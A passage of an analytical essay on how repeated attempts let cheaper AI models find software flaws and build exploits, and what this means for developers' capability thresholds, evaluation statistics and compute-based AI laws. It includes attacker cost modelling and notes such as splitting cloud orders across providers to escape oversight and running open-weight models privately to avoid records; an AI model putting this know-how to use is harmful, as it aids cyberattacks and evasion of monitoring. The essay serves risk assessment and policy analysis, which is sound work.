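Part of the increase came from spending 2.4 times as much. At July's cost per flaw, the October budget would have paid for finding about 390 flaws, which leaves about 560 unexplained. The obvious explanation is the better model, though OpenAI may also have improved the system around it. By October, three more months of repairs had made Linux a slightly harder target.

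At July's price, finding 948 flaws with the older model would cost $2.9 million, if it could find that many. The actual cost would be higher, because a search finds the easy flaws first. But the older model was already good enough for an attacker who needs only one flaw, and the difference in price was less than $2,000 per flaw.

This comparison is between two strong models released in the same year. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it called the model a meaningful step up in hacking ability. It had also found that the model could discover flaws and pieces of exploits but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. The July result doesn't contradict this finding, because taking full control of a machine that one can already use is only one stage of an attack.

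The Linux figures also provide a test of AISLE's argument about cheap models. At ten tokens per line, the 2.8 million lines are 28 million tokens. The smallest model in AISLE's test could read them once for about $3, or a thousand times for about $3,000. But if it flagged every target as vulnerable, as it did the repaired FreeBSD function, each reading would add about 5,000 reports to check. A weak model can therefore look for possible flaws cheaply enough to repeat the search almost without limit, and the main cost is checking which flaws are real.

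Slashdot reports that people reviewed the automatically checked findings before OpenAI sent them to the Linux developers. Repairs took even longer. Radar Digital says that by the end of the ten days of running and analysis, 61 of the flaws had been fixed in Linux and fixes for another 43 were on the way. Breunig's contest therefore depends on more than tokens, because a defender who outspends every attacker still has to get the fixes to users. Epoch's Firefox attacks started from fixes that had not yet reached them.

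### Private copies and live targets

The researchers ran all these searches on their own copies of the software, where a failed run alerts nobody and uses up only money and time.

Time can tightly limit repeated attempts. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, so an attacker can run only three 48-hour attempts in sequence before the target changes. An attacker whose model needs 299 attempts would have to run nearly all of them in parallel, which would cost about $299,000 at $1,000 per attempt. A strong model needs fewer machines as well as fewer tokens. Ament and colleagues recommend shortening the patch gap, which would hinder attackers with weak models the most.

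Attacking a live system involves extra work that attackers can't fully rehearse in private. Anthropic lists finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection as separate steps that each take effort. Alarms hinder weak models most, because they fail more often and failed attempts can trigger alarms.

Suppose an attack has a private stage, which the attacker can repeat, and a live stage with only one chance. A weak model builds a working exploit in 1% of private attempts and completes the live stage 20% of the time. For a strong model, the figures are 30% and 60%. With 299 private attempts for the weak model and 9 for the strong one, both have about a 95% chance of getting an exploit. Their overall chances of success are 19% and 58%. More private attempts cannot raise the weak model's overall chance above 20%.

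A skilled attacker could also divide the work, using a cheap, weak model to search for exploits in private and then carrying out the live stage of the attack by hand. The model's poor record on whole intrusions matters little to such an attacker, but more to someone without training, who needs the model to do everything.

### Harm since the open-weight releases

GLM-5.3's weights became public in August 2026, so criminals have had several months to use it. Fasano and colleagues judge that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, and add that defenders can benefit too. Their judgment concerns ability and access. The Firefox evidence is of the same kind, because the attacks took place offline and the researchers reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla. Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders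 more overall.

Counts of real attacks would measure something different and would be hard to interpret. Victims may recover an exploit but be unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on private machines, no company has a record of the conversation. Several months with few reported attacks would therefore be only weak evidence of safety. A rise in attacks would not by itself show that open-weight models were responsible, since closed models improved over the same period.

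### How far the claim holds at each stage

The frontier-only claim is wrong about spotting flaws. Small models can recognise some serious flaws in code that someone has selected for them, and older models did so at measurable rates in Heelan's runs. But success rates fall quickly when a model has to search more code, and models still differ sharply in how well they find subtle bugs like the one in OpenBSD. Schneier mentions an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model was just as good with more help from the user, but these limits make that too strong as a general claim.

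The choice of model matters less for confirming flaws when a program can check them. An exploit that takes control of a test machine is convincing evidence of a flaw, whichever model wrote it. Without such a check, weak models' false alarms can cancel out any savings, and more runs produce more false alarms. A person or a well-designed system can remove much of this disadvantage, which is the strongest part of AISLE's case.

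Frontier models lead in building exploits, though the lead seems to last months rather than years. antirez's view fits this stage better than the first, since an exploit often requires several discoveries that work together. It is still unknown how far repeated sampling can close the gap, because nobody in this dispute has reported giving an older model hundreds of attempts at a browser exploit that a frontier model can write. GLM-5.3's success on Firefox shows that attackers don't need the newest closed model for every target, but it failed on Chrome, so some targets may still require one.

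The claim is most plausible for whole intrusions into defended networks, where a model has to complete many steps in a row and any failure can end the attack. Even there, it holds only for attackers who rely on the model to carry out the whole attack without human help.

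## Safety frameworks that rest on capability thresholds

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide whether it is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The developer's tests usually involve far fewer attempts than a determined attacker could make after release, so it matters whether a model that rarely succeeds counts as crossing a capability threshold.

### What the written thresholds contain

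The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons. It crosses the higher one if it can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Neither threshold includes a number of attempts or a success rate, so it is unclear whether a model that gives the crucial advice once in 200 attempts would count as able to help.

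Anthropic's higher threshold does describe the user's resources, which are those of a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs $85, so one million dollars would buy about 11,800 runs, though such a team would also have to pay for laboratory work.

The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and its list of changes doesn't include the removal of one during 2026. So it seems that no written threshold required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April.

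Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research comes closest to setting a cost limit. One way to cross it is for the company's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive costs, meaning "within a factor of 5". A model that could do the work only at a hundred times the cost of the staff would not meet that condition.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definition of the "High" level in OpenAI's framework as of August 2025, which covers capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, a model reached High if it gave novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. This definition doesn't specify a number of attempts either.

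Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model during testing. The company replaced this with a more general requirement to match the efforts it expected from real adversaries. Taken literally, this requires testers to make many attempts, because an adversary can. In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers make several attempts and keep the best, but it believed the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

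### How developers score their tests

Developers publish test results in system cards, reports that accompany new models. The card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes results from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and Anthropic reports that the model far outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost every hacking test. The scoring rule determines how much readers can infer from such a lead about repeated attempts.

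Some tests, such as *CyberGym* (Z. Wang and colleagues, 2025), allow one attempt per task. In each of its 1,507 tasks, a model has to reproduce a known flaw from a description. Mythos Preview scored 83% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67%. To match Mythos Preview's score with more attempts, Opus would have to solve about half of the tasks it failed, and the published score can't show whether it would.

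On other tests, the score is the share of all attempts that succeed. According to Data Science Dojo, Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials on a test of finding and exploiting flaws, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. If Opus had the same 8.8% chance on every target, 24 attempts at each would be enough to match Mythos's single-attempt rate. Repeated attempts would help much less if Opus's successes cluster on a few easy targets.

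Averages are good for estimating how a model usually performs, but on a dangerous task, one success in five attempts may matter more than the four failures. Averaging gives the model only a fifth of a point for that task, while pass@5 counts it as solved. A card that reported both figures would help readers judge how much of the average comes from tasks the model solves reliably.

Sampling error adds to the problem. *HiBayES* (2025), a paper on the statistics of AI evaluation, gives the example of an 80% safety threshold and points out that a single reported score does not establish whether a model has reached it. A score of 82% on 100 tasks, for instance, has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

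### What a run of failures can rule out

If every attempt fails, the success rate p could still be above zero. To find the highest value that fits the result at 95% confidence, set the chance of n failures in a row to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. After ten failures the approximation gives 0.30 and the exact formula gives 0.26. (The 31% quoted for AISI's network tests comes from a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end.)

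If p is at its upper limit, a user who can afford k runs has a 1 − 0.05^(k/n) chance of at least one success. The table shows this chance for a user with 1,000 runs, along with the cost of each test at $85 per run.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible p | User's chance with 1,000 runs at that p | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | practically certain | $850 |
| 100 | 3.0% | practically certain | $8,500 |
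| 1,000 | 0.30% | 95% | $85,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 26% | $850,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 3% | $8.5 million |

If p is 26%, the user could expect about 260 successes in a thousand runs. That is the extreme case, but a far weaker model would also be a problem. If p is 0.3%, a thousand runs give a 95% chance of at least one success, yet a ten-run test has a 97% chance of producing only failures.

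A model that fails ten times may well have no chance of succeeding, so the upper limit should not be read as an estimate of p. Still, a developer who wants to rule out danger has to account for the upper limit. To show at 95% confidence that a user with k runs has at most a 5% chance of success, testers need about 58 × k attempts without a single success. For a user with 1,000 runs, that means about 58,000 attempts at a single task.

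Pooling results across tasks can hide a high success rate on one of them. If a model makes ten attempts at each of 40 tasks and fails all 400, its average success rate is probably below 0.75%. But the same result is compatible with a 26% chance of success per attempt on one task and no chance on the other 39. That one task could be enough for an attacker who needs only one working exploit.

Deciding that a model has not crossed a threshold can also depend on judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but said that such conclusions were becoming harder to reach confidently and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

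### Estimating rare successes

Since testers can rarely afford tens of thousands of attempts, researchers have looked for ways to estimate small success rates from fewer.

Kazdan and colleagues predict pass@k for a whole set of tasks. They assume that success rates across the tasks follow a Beta distribution, with parameters α and β, and choose the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely. The prediction is then

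pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. They also change which tasks get the attempts. Each new attempt goes to a task with the fewest successes so far, and among those to the one with the fewest attempts. Telling a 25% task from a 75% task is almost useless for predicting what happens after thousands of attempts, when the model will have solved both.

The researchers tested this on competition mathematics, competitive programming and harmful requests. In the main comparison, they used 10,000 attempts in total to predict coverage that they had measured separately with 10,000 attempts per problem. The predictions were much closer than those of earlier methods. An evaluator could therefore extrapolate a hundredfold or so on tasks like these, but nobody has tested the method this way on long hacking runs. The method also predicts an average over many tasks, not p for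 the one that worries the evaluator. And because a Beta distribution gives every task some chance of success, the prediction always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, even if some tasks are impossible.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study another kind of repetition, in which a user tries many different prompts. Each prompt has its own chance of producing a harmful answer, and most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest chances. A small test will probably miss the worst of these prompts.

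The researchers measure this chance, p, for each prompt in a small test and convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). For the highest scores, extreme value theory suggests a straight-line relationship:

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set. It was tested on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. In forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, and the method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

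Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would write one particular text, which can be calculated directly from its token probabilities. The chance that a hacking run succeeds can't be calculated this way, because many different sequences of commands could work. To apply the method to hacking, testers would first have to estimate p for each starting prompt through repeated runs, which would bring back the heavy sampling the method was meant to avoid.

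For long tasks, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed dividing the task into milestones. Testers start the model from each milestone, measure how often it reaches the next, and multiply those rates. Suppose a task has five stages and the model passes each 20% of the time. The chance of completing all five is 0.032%, and there is an 85% chance that 500 full runs would all fail. But 100 runs from each milestone, also 500 in total, would produce about 20 successes per stage and a usable estimate.

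Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested milestone-based estimates of success rates on ten tasks, mostly with GPT-4o, using 100 full runs per task and 100 runs per milestone. The estimates were good when they counted a full run as successful only if it passed every milestone in order. When they counted any run with the right final answer, as an attacker would, the method underestimated the success rate. On seven of the ten tasks, the true rate lay outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval.

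The bias arises because the milestones describe only one route, and a model can succeed by routes they leave out. With only 100 full runs for comparison, the experiment couldn't check the method at success rates far below 1%, where developers would most need it.

Højmark and colleagues also tested a second DeepMind method, in which an expert picks the most promising of several possible next steps. The method ranks these steps from most to least likely for the model, and if the expert picks the step ranked i, it multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)). This factor is at most one half, so on a ten-step task where every option would work, the estimate would be at most one in 1,024 even though the model would always succeed. They found that the method underestimated success on all the tasks, and that its estimates had little relation to the true rates.

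### An irreversible release

OpenAI faced this kind of threshold decision in August 2025, when it considered releasing the weights of GPT-OSS-120b, the model that antirez and AISLE later tested on the OpenBSD bug. A developer can add safeguards to a model it serves over the internet, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, therefore tried to make GPT-OSS-120b as dangerous as they could. They trained it not to refuse, gave it further training in biology with web browsing, and trained another version on 264 hacking exercises. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High level. On hacking, every version of GPT-OSS-120b did no better than o3, and neither model completed any of five simulated network exercises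 without hints. In biology, the specially trained version was roughly comparable to o3 on outside tests and mostly worse on OpenAI's own. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* states that the findings "contributed to our decision to release the model".

The study assumed a budget for training but no fixed number of attempts. Its confidence intervals for the hacking exercises used pass@12. To find out whether repetition alone could bring the model to a high level, Wallace and colleagues fitted the curve

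pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where α below 1 makes each further attempt add less. With α = 0.5, for example, 100 attempts would count as ten. From the fit they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level exercises. They thought this feasible for a well-resourced attacker working in private, such as one searching open-source code for flaws, but likely to deter anyone trying to stay unseen on a live system.

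That seems to understate the risk in the private case, given the attacker they had assumed. AISI reported an average cost of $10 per run for its narrow hacking tasks. At that rate, 367 attempts would cost $3,670, and someone with a million dollars could afford that many attempts on each of more than 270 challenges. GPT-OSS-120b would probably cost less per run than the models AISI used.

The estimate of 367 attempts could be too low or too high. The formula assumes that every challenge has the same p and that coverage eventually reaches 100%. If a few challenges are much harder than the rest, as on most benchmarks, 75% coverage could take more attempts or be impossible. Better tools could reduce the number, and Wallace and colleagues note that theirs were basic.

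The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks, because OpenAI can cut off a customer who makes too many suspicious attempts with o3. If GPT-OSS-120b succeeds half as often per attempt, an attacker needs about twice as many attempts, and nobody can cut them off. The failures on simulated networks are better evidence for the release, since a long chain of steps can make the chance of success per attempt too small for any realistic budget to overcome. But a dozen failures on one network would still be compatible with a success rate of 22%.

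### Why biology differs

An attacker can quickly test exploits on a private copy of a program, but testing a biological protocol requires laboratory work.

In a hypothetical case, 1% of a model's protocols would work, and each takes two weeks and $2,000 to test. Reaching a 95% chance of success takes 299 tests, which would cost about $600,000 and take more than eleven years if run one at a time. If a novice carries out a correct protocol properly only one time in five, the chance of success per test drops to 0.2% and the number of tests needed rises to 1,497. A failed test also gives the novice little reason to discard a protocol, since even a correct one would fail 80% of the time.

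In OpenAI's study, Wallace and colleagues collected several independent answers to each question in a multiple-choice test on biological threats and took the most common one, but this did not improve the score. AISI found a similar limit on HealthBench, a set of health questions, where every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work.

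Biological thresholds also concern what people can do with a model's help, so the natural way to test them is a trial with people. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly affect whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This is better evidence about practical help than scores on written questions, although it concerns models from mid-2025.

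Repeated attempts by different people can also produce rare successes. If a model enabled one novice in a thousand to complete a dangerous project, a trial in which all 153 participants used it would have an 86% chance of producing no such success. If the model were widely available and 10,000 people tried, about ten would succeed. A trial of this size can detect a large average benefit, but it can't rule out a rare one.

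### Thresholds with a price

One remedy is to put a budget into the threshold. A model would cross it if an attacker could reach a stated chance of success, s, for no more than a stated sum, M. With independent attempts that cost c each, the condition is

c × ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − p) ≤ M

This can reverse the order of two models. In the earlier invented example, a 95% chance of success cost $765 with the stronger model and $356 with the weaker one, so with a limit of $500, only the weaker model crosses. If checking each result costs $5, the totals rise to $810 for the stronger model and $1,851 for the weaker one, and neither crosses. So c has to include the whole cost of an attempt, because a developer who counted only tokens would get the wrong answer for tasks that are hard to check.

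A threshold like this needs updating as prices fall. In the same example, a model with p = 0.001 costs $3,564 to run enough times for a 95% chance of at least one success. If the price per run drops tenfold, the same model costs about $356, which is under the $500 limit. When p is known, the developer can recalculate the cost. But cheaper tokens also make longer runs affordable, which can raise p, so the developer would need to repeat some tests. For open weights, the developer has to consider future prices before release.

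Another proposal is to report results as a curve over a range of budgets. METR (2024) wanted a continuous measure of dangerous capability instead of a single threshold, partly so that developers could describe how much safety margin remained. AISI now argues for curves over compute and is working on "minimum informative budgets", large enough to show whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks. The budget also affects forecasts. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimated rate of progress in hacking was about 60% higher with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A developer that extrapolated from the smaller budget could expect to cross a threshold later than it would.

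A plateau, such as GPT-5.4 nano's on software bugs, doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit. A useful report would show how results change with both the length of each run and the number of runs, because the two can lead to different conclusions.

At least for tasks with many steps, a budget limit answers the fair objection that almost any model crosses a threshold if enough is spent. In the 30-step example, a 95% chance of success cost about $6,000 with the model that got each step right 90% of the time, and $3.8 billion with the one that managed 50%. Any limit between $10,000 and $1 billion would separate the two models. The choice of limit is still partly political, because a government can spend far more than a criminal gang.

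The expense of testing is a harder problem. A tester looking for a success can stop at the first one, after spending c/p on average, where c is the cost of a run and p is its chance of success. Showing that a model is safe takes much longer. If the limit is an attacker budget of $1 million, showing with 95% confidence that the attacker has at most a 50% chance of success at one task would take about $4.3 million of failed attempts. Showing that the chance is below 5% would take $58 million. Direct testing therefore costs several times as much as the attack it is meant to rule out, whatever the price of a run.

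Developers will have to rely on forecasts, or on evidence about which steps a model can't do. They could also be required to act on the upper limit for p instead of the best estimate. That would reward thorough testing, but after only ten failed attempts it would put nearly every model over the threshold, including harmless ones.

Anthropic dropped its fixed testing rules in 2024 because specific methods go out of date as research advances. A number of attempts written into a policy could also become outdated. A system card avoids that risk because it describes one model at one time, so it could give the number of attempts, the cutoff, the cost per attempt and the number of tasks solved at least once.

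## Laws that rest on training compute

Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes many attempts and much judgment. Legislators have mostly chosen something easier to measure, the amount of computation used to train the model.

### What the laws count

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer can dispute the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of users.

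California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher. According to the National Law Review, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The strictest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, these large developers must publish a transparency report for each model and a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers who exceed only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report.

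New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute threshold and revenue condition. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time, but it also requires large frontier developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

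None of these laws counts the compute used to run a finished model. The European and Californian rules do count some of the compute used to run a model during development. The EU Act's preamble includes generating artificial training data, and California's definition includes reinforcement learning. So the compute for a million attempts at training problems counts towards the threshold, but the compute for a customer's million attempts to break into a network with the finished model does not.

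California may revise its definitions soon. The state's Department of Technology must produce a report by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, recommending whether to update them (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

### Ability bought after release

A model's training compute is fixed when training stops, but the chance of at least one success keeps rising with the number of attempts. Someone other than the developer usually pays for those attempts, after any check at release. If the model's weights are open, the developer may never learn about the attempts.

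The legal total would barely change if it included the compute used to run the model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives the usual approximation that running a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and took 10^25 operations to train. A run of 100 million tokens then takes about 2 × 10^19 operations, and a thousand such runs take 2 × 10^22, which is 0.2% of the training total. An attacker would need half a million such runs to match the compute used in training.

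A separate limit on each user's inference compute would have to be very low to stop someone from making a thousand attempts at a task. A company whose programmers use AI agents all day could easily exceed it.

### How training and running compute trade off

Researchers have tried to measure how much running compute makes up for a given cut in training compute. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. To play equally well, a program with a tenth of the training compute needed about 15 times as much search during the game. This ratio doesn't carry over directly to repeated sampling, because the search used results from some branches to guide others, while repeated samples are independent.

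In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI examined several techniques, including repeated sampling. They estimated that when answers are easy to check, a developer could use repeated sampling to cut training compute by up to a factor of 1,000, but would need about a million times as much compute per task. When answers are hard to check, the largest saving was about tenfold, for roughly 30 times as much compute per task. The difficulty of checking therefore limited how far compute per task could replace training compute, as it does in the experiments on mathematics and programming.

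Later work found that the trade between training compute and running compute depends on the task. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared models given equal total compute on competition mathematics. A small model with extra running compute could beat one 14 times larger on problems that the small model already solved sometimes. On the hardest problems, more training was the better use of compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory, treating reasoning as a random path through a network of skills. Under that assumption, the best way to use running compute depends on the difficulty of the task and the ability of the language model.

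The Pythia models allow a rough estimate of how much repeated sampling can substitute for training compute. The 12-billion-parameter model is about 170 times the size of the 70-million-parameter one, and both were trained on the same text, so the larger model needs roughly 170 times as much compute both to train and to run. The next table converts the attempt ratios from Schaeffer and colleagues' fitted curves into compute.

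| Goal | Attempts by the small model for each one by the large model | Running compute, small model ÷ large model |
|---|---|---|
| Any problem | 50 | 0.3 |
| One random problem, 25% chance | 450 | 2.6 |
| One random problem, 50% chance | 2,500 | 15 |
| One random problem, 90% chance | 250,000 | 1,500 |

Someone who would accept a solution to any problem uses less compute for both training and running with the small model. For a 90% chance of solving one chosen problem, the small model still takes less compute to train but needs 1,500 times as much to run. The last two rows extrapolate beyond the number of attempts researchers made. These are tiny, old models, but the spread in the last column is a problem for any law based on training compute alone, because the danger from a model below the legal threshold depends on what its users want and how long they can keep trying.

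### Lines that stay put while costs fall

The clearest sign that the 10^26 threshold is becoming outdated comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases considerably fewer. A discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which makes it comparable with California's definition.

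By that definition, most of those Claude models are not frontier models. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" still allows Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to be above the threshold. Anthropic counts as a frontier developer if it has trained at least one model above it. Europe's lower threshold probably covers more of the Claude models, since a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, for example, exceeds 10^25 but not 10^26.

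Better training methods will bring more models under both compute thresholds. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls two- to sixfold each year. After two years, performance that once took 10^26 operations would take between 2.5 × 10^25 and 2.8 × 10^24. At the faster rate, a new model could match the performance of one trained at California's threshold while staying below Europe's as well.

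Attempts are also getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed budget buys about 170 times as many attempts at the same level of ability after two years (13 × 13 = 169).

Suppose an attacker has $1,000, each run costs $85, and each run has a one in a thousand chance of success. The attacker can pay for 11 runs, which give a 1.1% chance of at least one success. Two years later, a run at the same level of ability costs about 50 cents. The attacker can then afford almost 2,000 runs, which raises the chance to 86% even if no developer has trained a more capable model.

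That projection could easily be wrong in either direction. Much of the fall comes from newer and more efficient models, so the attacker would have to switch models to benefit from it. A new model with the same benchmark score may have a different p on a hacking task. The rate of decline also varies between benchmarks. On one PhD-level science test, the cost per question of scoring 75% fell 750-fold, from 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Non-computing costs, such as laboratory work or an expert's time, will not fall nearly as fast.

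Some proposed international agreements would rely on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN called Kaplan's figures bad news for such plans, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might be enough. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities take, and guessed that a model as strong as Claude Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 operations to train, even with the newest methods. But someone who can make thousands of attempts may not need a model that strong.

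### Ord on what changes

Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model of agents' success rates, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the wider effects of extra running compute depend on where it goes. If users add it after release, training thresholds stop working as intended, since a model below the threshold can perform like one above it. If developers use it during training, for instance by having a model reason at length and then training a new model on the results, the effects are harder to predict. At one extreme, this could become a form of self-improvement, in which each model helps produce a better one.

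Ord also expected high running costs to have some reassuring effects. If a model needs a lot of computing per task to perform at its best, anyone who steals its weights, or downloads them if they are open, still has to pay for that computing. The first human-level systems would also have less impact, because few people could afford to run many copies.

That reassurance depends on running costs staying high. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 each, which an ordinary criminal could afford. If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, an equivalent attack will cost about $6 in two years.

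### The case for a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept that they measure danger only roughly. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend them as an initial filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, and warn against using them alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. They note that training compute tracks capability reasonably well across models and that a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Outsiders can also check the compute figure against a developer's use of chips, whereas a developer could make a model look weaker on a capability test by trying less hard to get good results from it.

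GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a policy report on how California should carry out SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about risks to inform later rules. Developers above the law's training-compute threshold have to report, but the law lets them choose how to manage risk. For these developers, repeated sampling therefore matters mainly to the quality of their tests.

Training compute may also predict which models benefit most from large inference budgets. AISI found that newer models gained more from extra tokens in hacking tests, and in experiments on small models, more training compute made coverage rise faster with the number of attempts. This supports using training compute to decide which models a law covers, but the case is weaker than it was in 2024 because a new model no longer needs more training compute than an older one. If Claude models trained with fewer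 than 10^26 operations can advance the frontier, a threshold at that level misses some of the models that benefit most from large inference budgets.

Missing a dangerous model is a worse error for a compute threshold than covering a harmless one, which only gives the developer some extra paperwork. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the law may never require anyone to examine it. A small company that trains an efficient model and releases the weights could be exempt from California's strictest duties on two separate grounds, too little compute and too little revenue. The European Commission's power to designate models below its threshold helps if someone notices the model in time.

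### Tests, money and cloud customers

One alternative is to make developers test their models with a stated number of attempts. In November 2026, California's government published recommendations that come close to this. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It would also be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The announcement doesn't specify how many attempts the tests should use.

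If the tests did allow as many attempts as an attacker could afford, they would account for repeated sampling. But they would have the same problems as company thresholds, mainly the expense of showing that a rare success won't happen and the need to retest as prices fall. Testing during deployment would identify a model that became dangerous only because attempts got cheaper. The developer of a closed model could then add safeguards, but for a model with open weights it would be too late.

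Another option is to regulate developers by how much they spend. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill, HB 4668, that covers any organisation that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, regardless of training compute. A proposed Californian ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several measures of size alongside the 10^26 compute threshold, including a valuation above $10 billion and more than $500 million a year in AI research spending.

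A spending rule would easily cover the largest companies. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Unlike a compute threshold for each model, a spending rule can also cover a large developer's efficient models, which now seems a real advantage. But a user can buy any number of attempts without affecting what the developer spent on training, so a spending rule fails to account for repeated sampling, just as a compute threshold does.

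The same is true of a limit on all the compute companies use to improve their models. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) work out which activities a limit meant to slow AI progress should cover. Such a limit could delay the next model, but attackers could still run existing models.

Governments could instead monitor the customers who rent large amounts of computing power. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. Training suits this kind of oversight because it needs thousands of closely connected chips running for weeks. At 3 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, a training run of 10^25 operations would take about 3,900 chips 100 days.

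A thousand hacking runs with the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier would take 100 such chips about eight days. The runs don't have to communicate, so an attacker could split the order and rent ten chips from each of ten companies. Oversight based on the size of the order would therefore miss most repeated sampling. Monitoring what customers do might catch more, but the companies that served GLM-5.3 during the Firefox study did not block the work, and no provider would see the activity of an attacker who uses private machines.

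### A limit on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed measuring how well a model predicts text. For a passage of T tokens, the loss is

loss = −(1/T) × the sum of ln(probability given to each actual next token)

and perplexity is e^loss. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2. Better prediction lowers both numbers. Researchers take the measurement after pretraining, the first stage of training.

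Pachocki expects important new abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's own test data. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

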